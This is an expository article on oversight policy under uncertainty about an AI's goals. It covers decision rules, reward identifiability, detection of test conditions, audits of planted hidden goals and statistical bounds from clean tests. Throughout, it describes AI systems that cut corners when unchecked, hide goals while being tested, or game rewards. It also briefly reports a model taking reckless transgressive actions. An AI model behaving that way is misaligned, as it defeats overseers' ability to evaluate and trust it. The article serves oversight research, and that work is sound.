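# Deployment and oversight policies that stay safe across uncertainty about an AI's alignment

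## The decision: one set of safeguards for several possible goals

An organisation that deploys an advanced AI system has to decide how closely to watch it, what to let it do on its own and when to stop it. The right choices depend on the system's goals, which nobody can observe directly. Tests and audits narrow the possibilities, but they often leave more than one, and safeguards that suit one possible set of goals can be wasteful or disastrous under another. Choosing safeguards is therefore a problem of decision under uncertainty, and most of the tools for it come from statistics, economics and operations research.

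The overseer is the person or organisation that decides how to oversee the AI. A hypothesis is a possible account of the AI's goals, precise enough to predict how the AI behaves in each situation. "The AI is helpful" is too vague to be a hypothesis because it doesn't imply, for instance, what the AI does when it finds a shortcut that no reviewer will notice. The overseer chooses an oversight policy, which is a rule that sets monitoring (how much of the AI's work someone checks), permissions (which actions the AI may take without further approval) and a fallback (what takes over when an alarm sounds or the evidence no longer supports the current permissions). The rule may depend on what the overseer has seen so far, so "check one output in twenty, and every second one after the first anomaly" is a single policy.

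### Policies, hypotheses and payoffs

Let H be the set of hypotheses that the overseer refuses to rule out, and let U(π, h) be the payoff of policy π if hypothesis h is true. The payoff measures the value of the AI's work, the resources spent checking it and any damage it does on one scale. The overseer would pick the policy with the highest U(π, h) if h were known, but must instead commit to one policy for all of H. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe the same structure for decisions of any kind: a set of available actions, a set of possible "states of nature" that the decision maker must specify in advance, and a welfare function that assigns a value to each pair of action and state.

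*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives a small example in which one choice has to cover both an aligned and a misaligned AI. A designer knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients and fails for the rest. The designer scores 1 for each patient treated rightly and −1 for each treated wrongly, and can let an AI use a patient attribute that also splits the population 40 to 60. At best, the attribute identifies exactly the patients who benefit, the AI reports this truthfully, and the average payoff is 0.4. At worst, the AI reports a false pattern that agrees with everything the designer already knows, the designer treats the 60% who do not benefit, and the average payoff is −0.6. Withholding the attribute and treating nobody yields 0 whether or not the AI is aligned. The designer cannot give the attribute only to an aligned AI, because the two kinds of AI are indistinguishable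 when the choice is made.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, point out that an AI with wider reach also encounters problems that people would never have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. U(π, h) for a permissive policy therefore has to account for the situations the policy itself creates, which testing the AI on today's human workload would miss.

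The uncertainty in H is about what the AI wants, whereas research on assistance games deals with uncertainty about what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines a standard assistance game as one in which a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows and the robot has to learn. The best-known result concerns the off switch. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it, an agent accepts being interrupted only when it is unsure what its utility function is and treats the human's actions as evidence about it. These games assume that the AI shares the human's goals. An overseer choosing safeguards does not know whether it does, so Herrmann and colleagues treat the decision to delegate as a question that comes before the cooperative one. Any reassurance from assistance games holds only under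 those hypotheses in H on which the AI really works that way. An overseer may also be unsure about human values, but that doubt makes the individual payoffs uncertain, whereas doubt about the AI's goals leaves open which hypothesis's payoffs apply.

### An invented example

Suppose testing has left three hypotheses: the AI is aligned (A), it cuts corners when unchecked (B), or it has other goals but behaves well when tested (C). As a best guess, the overseer assigns them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and can choose among four policies. All the figures are invented for illustration.

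| Policy | A (0.90) | B (0.09) | C (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 100 | 20 | −1000 |
| Limited permissions with sampled review | 80 | 50 | −100 |
| Human approval of every consequential action | 40 | 35 | −10 |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual first step is to discard dominated policies. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus on this step, but it eliminates none of the policies here. Full autonomy is best under A, limited permissions under B and no deployment under C. Human approval beats limited permissions under C and beats no deployment under A and B. To choose among these policies, the overseer needs a rule for weighing performance under one hypothesis against performance under another.

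### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

The expected-value rule multiplies each policy's payoff under a hypothesis by the hypothesis's weight w(h), adds the results, and selects the policy with the largest sum, Σ w(h)U(π, h). For full autonomy the sum is 0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × 20 − 0.01 × 1000 = 81.8. The sum is 75.5 for limited permissions, 39.05 for human approval and 0 for no deployment, so the rule selects full autonomy.

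It assumes that the overseer can state one set of weights and defend it. In this example the choice depends heavily on the weight of C. If A and B stay in their ratio of ten to one while the weight of C grows, limited permissions overtake full autonomy above about 1.7%, human approval ranks first above about 30%, and no deployment ranks first only above about 80%. The overseer would have to defend the difference between 1% and 2% for C, a hypothesis under which the AI behaves well when tested.

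Herrmann and colleagues nonetheless use expected utility. They prove that willingness to delegate every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment, while delegation in a particular context can be worthwhile despite significant misalignment if the AI is accurate or capable enough. Dominitz and Manski are warier of stated priors, and in writing about survey non-response they object to a Bayesian method that requires a prior where researchers have little credible basis for choosing one. Their objection also applies to C with some force.

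Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in his 1950 book on statistical decisions, needs no weights. It selects the policy whose lowest payoff over H is highest. The lowest payoffs here are −1000, −100, −10 and 0, so the overseer does not deploy. *You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) describes Wald's approach as guarding against the least favourable of all possible priors. The two descriptions agree because a policy's average payoff under any prior is at least its lowest payoff, and equals it when the prior puts all its weight on the worst hypothesis. The choice is therefore the same whether the probability of C is one in a billion or one in a hundred, as long as C remains in H.

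Leonard Savage criticised this pessimism in his 1951 review of Wald's book and proposed minimax regret. The regret of a policy π under h is the difference between the best available policy's payoff under h and its own, or max U(π′, h) − U(π, h), where the maximum is over all available policies π′. The overseer chooses the policy whose largest regret under any h is smallest.

| Policy | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Maximum regret |
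|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 0 | 30 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Limited permissions | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Human approval | 60 | 15 | 10 | 60 |
| No deployment | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Human approval has the lowest maximum regret of any single policy, at 60. A lottery that picks limited permissions with probability 5/13 and human approval otherwise would lower the maximum expected regret to about 44.6. Minimax regret uses no weights either, but it treats a missed gain as equally bad as a loss of the same size. No deployment under A and limited permissions under C both have a regret of 100, although the overseer misses some useful work in the first case and suffers actual harm in the second. Anyone who thinks such harm matters more has to include that difference in the payoffs beforehand.

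### What divides the rules

Savage objected that maximin could lead a decision maker to ignore even extensive information. Suppose that, in the example, an audit exposes C 99 times in 100 and never raises a false alarm under A or B, which is far better than any overseer could expect. Deploying with human approval after a clean result, and not deploying otherwise, then has a value of 40 under A, 35 under B and −0.1 under C. Because the minimum is still below zero, maximin still selects no deployment, and the audit makes no difference to an overseer who follows it. The audit does change the choice under minimax regret, since limited permissions after a clean result have a maximum regret of only 20. However, minimax regret may not always avoid this problem. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, notes a later suggestion by Giovanni Parmigiani that it suffers from the same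 flaw.

When policies are ranked by maximum regret, the order of two policies can depend on a third, which cannot happen under expected value or maximin. A reckless fifth policy that paid 200 under A, 20 under B and −2000 under C would have a maximum regret of 2000, so the rule would never select it. But it would raise the best attainable payoff under A from 100 to 200, which would raise the maximum regret of human approval to 160 and that of limited permissions to only 120. The overseer would then switch to limited permissions. Someone therefore has to decide which policies are really available before any regrets are computed.

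Another way to compare the rules is by the axioms that single out each one, as Milnor (1951) did for criteria of this type in *Games Against Nature*. His symmetry axiom reflects the absence of probabilities by requiring that preferences not depend on how the states are labeled, so the overseer may not discount C merely for being C. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, showed that symmetry is less restrictive than it seems. If every payoff possible in some bad states lies below every payoff possible in the good ones, a rule that ignores the bad states and applies maximin to the rest satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin. This remains true if the ranges touch without overlapping further. In the invented table, no payoff under C exceeds 0 and no payoff under A or B is below 0, so if those are the only payoffs possible,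 the overseer can ignore C and still satisfy the axioms. If an aligned AI could also cause expensive accidents, the ranges would overlap and the argument for maximin would apply again.

Ignoring C has a large effect. Over A and B alone, maximin and minimax regret both select limited permissions. So for the rules that use no weights, including or excluding a hypothesis affects the choice much as its probability does in the expected-value rule. Dominitz and Manski describe two errors in choosing the set H: making it too small, which relies on strong belief without a credible foundation ("incredible certitude"), and making it too large, which discards credible information ("nihilism"). Decision theory does not determine where H should lie between these extremes, and on their account it does not rank the three rules either.

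### Sets of probabilities

An overseer may have some idea of the weights without being able to name them exactly. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* takes up Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which numerical probabilities can represent, and uncertainty, which they cannot. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from Ellsberg's thought experiment. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People tend to be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in either urn, but they prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn fits those preferences, since red and black cannot both be less likely than one half.

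Gilboa and Schmeidler explain this by proposing that people hold a set of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. They derived this rule, maxmin expected utility, from axioms about preferences, two of which are distinctive. Uncertainty aversion says that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either, and certainty-independence says that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. For the overseer, the set consists of weightings of H. The rule is expected value if the set contains a single weighting, and maximin if it contains every possible weighting. Such a set is called an ambiguity set, and a policy's lowest expected payoff over it is the policy's worst-case value. Distributionally robust optimization works with sets between the two extremes, usually built around a best estimate.

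An overseer who tests an AI in one setting and deploys it in another can be wrong about both the weights on H and what each hypothesis predicts about deployment. Adusumilli imagines a similar problem in which a decision maker, Alice, must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States based on a trial run only in Pennsylvania. She has no prior over the drug's effect, and she also doubts that the trial measures the effect she cares about. Adusumilli treats these doubts separately, first allowing every prior and then widening the set by a fixed distance to account for error in the assumed link between effect and data.

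### Markov decision processes

Oversight involves repeated decisions, and the standard model for these is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a transition kernel P that gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of reaching s′ when action a is taken in state s, and a probability distribution over starting states. Given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on earlier history. A policy maps the observed history to an action or a probability distribution over actions, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. The value of a policy π is R(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where rₜ is the reward in period t, γ is a discount factor (0 ≤ γ < 1) that reduces the weight of later rewards,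 and E is the probability-weighted average over possible histories. In an oversight problem, the overseer chooses the policy. The states might be normal operation, an open warning and an incident, the actions are monitoring and permission settings, and the AI's behavior is represented in the transition kernel. Each hypothesis h therefore has its own kernel P_h, and a policy's payoff under h is U(π, h) = R(π, P_h).

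## Why evidence about an AI's goals leaves several hypotheses standing

An overseer can rule out a hypothesis about an AI's goals when the AI behaves differently from what the hypothesis predicts. But if two hypotheses predict the same behavior in every situation the overseer can observe, more observation of the same kind cannot separate them. Statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable if even unlimited data would narrow it only to a set of values, and an AI's goals are usually partially identifiable.

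### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer an agent's reward function from its actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal in a Markov decision process, and the set is large. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, so observed behaviour can never rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by preferring rewards that separate the observed policy most sharply from other policies. This method selects a single reward function but doesn't guarantee that it is the agent's.

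Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward leave the data unchanged. One is potential shaping, which takes any bounded function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole history the additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so no action can influence it. Another change shifts reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. If an agent chooses better actions more often but not always, according to a standard formula, its policy determines the reward only up to these two changes. A perfectly optimal agent's policy is consistent with even more rewards, because it shows which actions are best but not by how much. These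 results assume unlimited data, so collecting more would not remove the ambiguity.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, since all the rewards that fit the evidence recommend the same policy. It can matter a great deal when the environment changes. Suppose an AI can either submit its work or ask a person for help, and testers review half of all submissions. A plain reward gives 1 for any submission, while an evasive reward gives 0 for a reviewed submission and 2 for an unreviewed one. Both give 1.5 for asking. During testing, a submission is worth 1 on average under either reward, so the AI asks for help. After release, the overseer reviews only one submission in twenty. A submission is still worth 1 under the plain reward but now averages 1.9 under the evasive one, so an AI with the evasive reward submits its work instead of asking.

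Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's consequences differ between training and deployment, then for any number, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and gives the action that expected value in deployment. The proof relies on shifting reward between next states, so the reward must depend on the next state, as it does in this example, and not only on the current state and action.

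The same authors show that combining two data sources narrows the set of hypotheses whenever each resolves some ambiguity that the other leaves. For agents that randomise their actions to a known degree, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show how to resolve the ambiguity by observing them pursue the same reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. In the example, a test with one review in twenty would have exposed the evasive reward. But this assumes that the agent pursues its reward in the same way in every environment, including those it can recognise as tests.

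### When behaviour depends on being tested

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) drops that assumption. In its framework, a hypothesis determines a policy that may depend on both the interaction so far and a cue, meaning anything correlated with being tested, such as a prompt's formatting. The main theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour on only a finite set of interaction histories, that some hypotheses allow behaviour to depend on the cue, and that two different hypotheses agree on all the tested histories but diverge on others. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test limited to those histories can tell the two hypotheses apart. This is because the probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's choices and the AI's responses. Both are the same under the two hypotheses, so any given record is as likely under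 one as under the other.

The assumption that tests cover a finite set of histories is true of all testing. The conclusion follows almost by definition from the other assumption, that two hypotheses agree in tests and diverge elsewhere. The cue isn't strictly needed, since an AI could also behave differently in situations that nobody thought to test, but it allows behaviour to diverge even when the tests closely resemble real tasks. The theorem is therefore a reason for the overseer to keep C in H, but it doesn't estimate how likely C is. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that good behaviour implies deception or that testing is useless.

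A simulation shows how differently two agents with similar test results can behave in deployment. Each agent has to cross a 10-by-10 grid with deadly lava tiles. Visible guardrails surround the bridge in every test layout but in only half of the deployment layouts. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when the guardrails are missing. Over 100,000 episodes in each setting, the careful agent failed in 0.009% of tests and 0.024% of deployment episodes, while the other failed in 0.008% and 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. The model gave the right label on every unseen prompt. When the announcements were reworded, it did so in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, mostly because it gave no valid label.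 Behaviour that depends on a test cue is therefore easy to train deliberately, though this is weak evidence about whether ordinary training produces it. The failure under rewording is also a reason to vary how tests look.

The information in the cue also limits how much the AI's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let I be the information, in nats, that the cue carries about which setting the AI is in, and suppose the two settings are equally likely. Then I is 0 if the cue reveals nothing and about 0.69 if it fully reveals the setting. Because the AI can react to the setting only through the cue, the probability of any action can differ between testing and use by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the limit is 10 percentage points. Making tests look like real work reduces the possible gap, but a gap of 10 points would still be far too large for a disastrous action.

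### What clean tests do to the example

In the invented example, the overseer began with probabilities of 90% for A (aligned), 9% for B (cuts corners) and 1% for C (hides other goals when tested). Suppose that an AI would fail 1% of tests under B and none under A or C, and that this AI passes 500 independent tests. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of that result under the hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The chance of passing all 500 tests is 1 under A and C but 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, under B. The probability of B therefore falls from 9% to about 0.06%, while A rises from 90% to 98.8% and C rises from 1.0% to 1.1%.

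The probability of C rises because C takes a share of the probability that B loses. Any number of clean tests leaves the odds of A against C at 90 to 1, so this evidence can never raise C above 1.1% or lower it. Under the expected-value rule, the tests raise the score for full autonomy from 81.8 to about 88 and the score for limited permissions from 75.5 to 78. This strengthens the case for full autonomy, although its payoff under C is still −1000.

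The result depends on C never slipping. If C failed one test in a thousand, 500 clean tests would reduce it to about 0.7%. An overseer therefore gains from tests on which a hypothesis like C would find it hard to behave exactly as A does. (How to turn clean tests into statistical limits without starting probabilities is the subject of the next section.)

### Inferring a language model's reward

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning applies the same rule to reward functions and produces a probability distribution over them instead of a single answer. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models whose training goal the researchers knew. They used reinforcement learning to make a model less toxic, with an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, they collected a short continuation (o⁺) from the retrained model and another (o⁻)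 from the original. They then tried to recover the reward from these pairs.

It assumes that the reward for a text o is R(o) = θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of numerical features taken from the language model's own representation of the text and θ is a list of unknown weights. The steps are as follows:

1. The prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution centred on zero.
2. The Bradley–Terry likelihood sets the probability that the reward favours o⁺ over o⁻ at 1/(1 + exp(−α(R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)))), where α is a fixed constant. A larger difference in reward makes the preference more certain.
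3. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior distribution over θ. The exact posterior is intractable, so the method approximates it with a separate normal distribution for each weight. It processes the data in five rounds and uses each round's posterior as the next round's prior.
4. Uncertainty checks separate doubt about θ from texts that are ambiguous in themselves, and look for inputs on which the inferred reward is unreliable.
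5. Policy-level validation retrains the original language model on the posterior's average reward and compares the result with training on the real classifier.

The main experiments used the RealToxicityPrompts dataset and seven language models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. The inferred reward ranked the two texts correctly in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a separate helpfulness dataset, accuracy was about 73% for both models. To test the uncertainty checks, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts. The variance of the inferred reward identified the affected outputs with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, while a toxicity classifier alone stayed below 0.6. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)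 In the validation step, the reward from the first round produced incoherent fragments that avoided toxic words. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the real classifier did.

The paper also reports that the posterior narrowed. Its log volume was −196 when the data were processed in a single round and −897 after five rounds, although accuracy was nearly the same (76% and 75%). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether data arrive together or in batches. If both runs used the same pairs, the difference comes from the approximation, not the evidence.

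The method can't detect a goal that doesn't show in the sampled texts. If the pairs never differ along some direction in the feature space, the likelihood is flat in that direction and the posterior there is the same as the prior. C produces the same test outputs as A, so the audit would return the same reward for both. The method also uses only single replies of about 20 tokens, which reveal little about plans that unfold over time. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards over fixed features are restrictive.

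*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear reward with a neural network that learns to pick out the retrained model's response from several by the original. The network's scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the known rewards. The researchers then split the score into interpretable features and identified those behind reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task well) with over 90% precision. But finding those features requires some examples of the hacking, so an overseer needs to know roughly what to look for. *IR3* also acknowledges that many rewards can explain the same policy.

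### Audits of planted goals

Researchers can measure how often an audit finds a hidden goal by planting one in a model and asking an investigator who doesn't know what it is to find it. In the largest test of this kind, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country's interests, and not to confess it. The investigator, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

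With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another language model to generate many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the target had been trained. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of targets and 22.2% on the hardest. The agent also missed evidence it already had. For a target that cheated on programming tests, one tool displayed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. So an audit can fail because nobody has thought of the right hypothesis, even when the evidence for it is available.

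These rates determine how much a failed search should lower the probability of C. If an audit would detect C with probability d and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing multiplies the odds of C by 1 − d. With d at 58%, the probability of C falls from 1.1% to about 0.5%, and with d at 22.2%, it falls only to about 0.9%. Repeating the same audit would add less evidence each time, because a similar search is likely to miss the same goal.

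Both halves of that supposition are doubtful. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that unmodified Llama 3.3 70B gave false confessions on 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions and even affirmed that it had a hidden objective. The detection rates may also not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges more diffusely, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours extend to natural ones. However, more capable investigators might do better than Claude Haiku 4.5.

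Newer methods have had more success on selected targets. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and kept the 7 that showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. The method worked on all 7. Since the screening removed weak or inconsistent behaviours, the result is little evidence about whether the method would uncover a goal that appears only rarely.

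### Can the AI tell that it is being tested?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how well 12 language models could distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use when the two were mixed together. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each developer's newest closed model outscored its older ones. A score of 0.89 implies that some cut-off flags tests at least 53 percentage points more often than real use. An AI that acted on such a signal could therefore change its behaviour in about half of all cases, and Santos-Grueiro's limit of √(2I) would provide little assurance.

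Developers also see test awareness in their own tests. Anthropic's 2026 system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for Claude Mythos 5 describes rates of test awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

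Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals of test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. A model's statements about being tested may therefore be a poor guide to whether recognising the test affects its behaviour.

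Test awareness also weakens the evidence against B. Suppose B recognises four tests in five and cuts no corners in those. Its failure rate in testing falls from 1% to 0.2%, so after 500 clean tests the probability of B is about 3.5% instead of 0.06%. An overseer who ignored test awareness would underestimate that probability by a factor of more than fifty, even if C were ruled out.

### Evidence from inside the AI

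The impossibility result concerns only behaviour. Santos-Grueiro points out that an overseer who also records the AI's internal activations may be able to distinguish two hypotheses that predict identical actions, because the computations behind those actions can differ. This is the best reply to the theorem and is correct in principle, but in practice it works only if current tools can read the difference. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that those tools are good enough for guarantees.

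Tools that read or alter activations have a modest record so far. In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, but did 3 to 4 points worse than conversation alone on targets with the stronger training against confession. They can help a great deal in particular cases. For a target that was biased against AI regulation, one such tool raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, though two tools that needed no access to activations reached 15 in 16.

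The choice of internal signal also matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguish internally between tests and real use. This does not favour C over A, because an aligned AI can recognise a test too. The overseer learns more by suppressing the signal and checking whether the AI's behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Interpretability can also reveal something about intent. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos 5 was aware that some reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out.

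Even an imperfect check of this kind would help. Suppose it raised an alarm for 90% of AIs like C and 5% of AIs like A. After the 500 clean tests, no alarm would lower the probability of C from 1.1% to about 0.1%, while an alarm would raise it to about 17%, enough for the expected-value rule to switch from full autonomy to limited permissions. But these rates are invented, and measuring real ones requires AIs that are known to have goals like C's. At present, researchers have to plant such goals themselves, so an overseer who relies on the check assumes that goals nobody planted would look much the same inside the AI as planted ones.

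## Turning test results into limits on the set

In the last section, the overseer needed starting probabilities to turn 500 clean tests into new probabilities for A, B and C with Bayes' rule. Using classical statistics, the overseer can work without starting probabilities to remove hypotheses that fit the test record badly, and to put an upper bound on how often failures occur under those that remain.

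### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose an AI completes n independent tasks without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%. This is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3, so a thousand tasks without a failure give a bound of about 0.3%. The 95% means that an AI with a failure rate above the bound would complete all n tasks without failing less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular AI's failure rate is below the bound, which would require a prior to calculate.

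An overseer can use the same reasoning to choose which hypotheses stay in H. After 500 clean tests, the overseer might keep every hypothesis under which this record had a probability of at least 5%. B drops out if the AI it describes would fail 1% of tests. If that AI recognises most tests and would fail only 0.2% of them, the record had a probability of 37% and B stays. A and C stay in either case.

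How tight a bound needs to be depends on how much harm a failure does. If each task adds 1 unit of value and each failure loses 1,000, the worst-case value per task after 1,000 clean tasks is 1 − 0.003 × 1,000 = −2, and the overseer would need about 3,000 clean tasks to raise it to zero. The bound also covers only the chance of failure on a single task. An AI that fails 0.3% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tasks, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that a clean record limits the risk of a long campaign only when combined with a model of how much harm failures do.

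Rare failures are hard to rule out in this way. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. This result shifts the odds toward a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but toward 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Better tests help more than extra prompts. If a procedure provokes failure in 90% of trials with a risky AI and 10% with an acceptable one, a single clean trial shifts the odds by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to shift the odds between 0.1% and 0.05% by as much. The 90% and 10% rates are illustrative, and an overseer would have to measure the actual rates on AIs already known to be risky or acceptable.

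### Conservative Bayesian inference

An overseer often knows something before testing starts, though not enough to justify a full prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which reliability engineers developed for safety-critical software, uses only the part that the assessor can defend. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to autonomous vehicles in these steps:

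1. The assessor states a partial belief, such as a confidence θ that the failure rate X is at most some engineering goal ε.
2. The method considers every prior distribution consistent with that belief. There are infinitely many.
3. Bayes' rule updates each of them on the test record.
4. The assessor reports the least favourable result, such as the lowest posterior probability that X is at most a required bound p.

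This resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule of judging a bet by the worst prior in a set, applied after updating. The search in step 4 has an exact answer. For a clean record of n trials and a goal ε below p, Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives the lowest posterior confidence as

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The worst-case prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε, the highest that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p. Of the unacceptable rates, those just above p are the hardest to rule out with a clean record.

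The table compares how many clean trials are needed for 95% confidence. The AI column is invented and uses a required bound of 0.3% and a goal of 0.01%. The vehicle column, from Zhao and colleagues, uses the fatality rate of human drivers as the required bound and a rate 100 times lower as the goal.

| Method | AI tasks | Vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| Classical bound, no prior | 998 | 275 million |
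| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 90% | 258 | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 10% | 1,771 | 476 million |

A strong prior belief reduces the testing needed by about three quarters, so the overseer needs good grounds for it. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting them by verifying a simple safety subsystem that doesn't rely on machine learning. No amount of clean testing supports a bound below ε, because the stated belief would still hold if every acceptable rate were exactly ε.

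They also warn that no single prior is worst for every question. The prior that minimises confidence in a bound differs from the one that maximises the expected failure rate. Using one in place of the other always errs towards optimism, because the right prior is by definition the one that gives the worst answer. Take the invented AI with θ = 90% after 100 clean tasks. The lowest confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.3% is 92.3%. The prior that is worst for the expected failure rate puts the doubtful 10% at a rate of about 1.04%. The 100 clean tasks are stronger evidence against a rate that high, so the resulting confidence is 96.2%. An overseer who required 95% confidence and used this prior would approve the AI by mistake, believing the calculation to be cautious.

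Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe this kind of conservatism as "relative, not absolute". Their *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) shows that logs which record failures but not their type can lead to optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. An overseer's logs should therefore distinguish missed alarms from false alarms.

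### Choosing the radius from data

Planning with a Markov decision process requires limits on whole rows of the transition kernel, one row for each pair of state and action. The usual approach uses the average row in the data as the nominal estimate and includes in the set every row within some radius of it. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) measure distance as the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities (the next section compares other distances) and describe two ways to set the radius ψ.

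A confidence region uses a formula that holds whatever the true kernel is:

ψ = √[(2/n) ln(S·A·2^S/δ)],

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, n the number of observed transitions from the given state and action, and δ the permitted chance of error. If the overseer collected data again and again, the regions would all contain the truth in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the repetitions. A credible region starts from a prior instead. It uses the smallest ψ for which the posterior probability of the true row lying further away is below δ/(SA), and it contains the truth with probability 1 − δ given the data actually observed.

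The general formula is very loose for rare events. With three states (normal, warning and incident), three actions, δ = 5% and 1,000 transitions that all ended in the normal state, the radius ψ is about 0.12. Moving probability from one state to another changes two entries, so the set allows an incident probability of up to half of ψ, or 6%. Halving the radius takes four times as much data. A bound of the 3/n kind, adjusted to cover all nine state-action pairs together, would give about 0.5% with the original 1,000 transitions.

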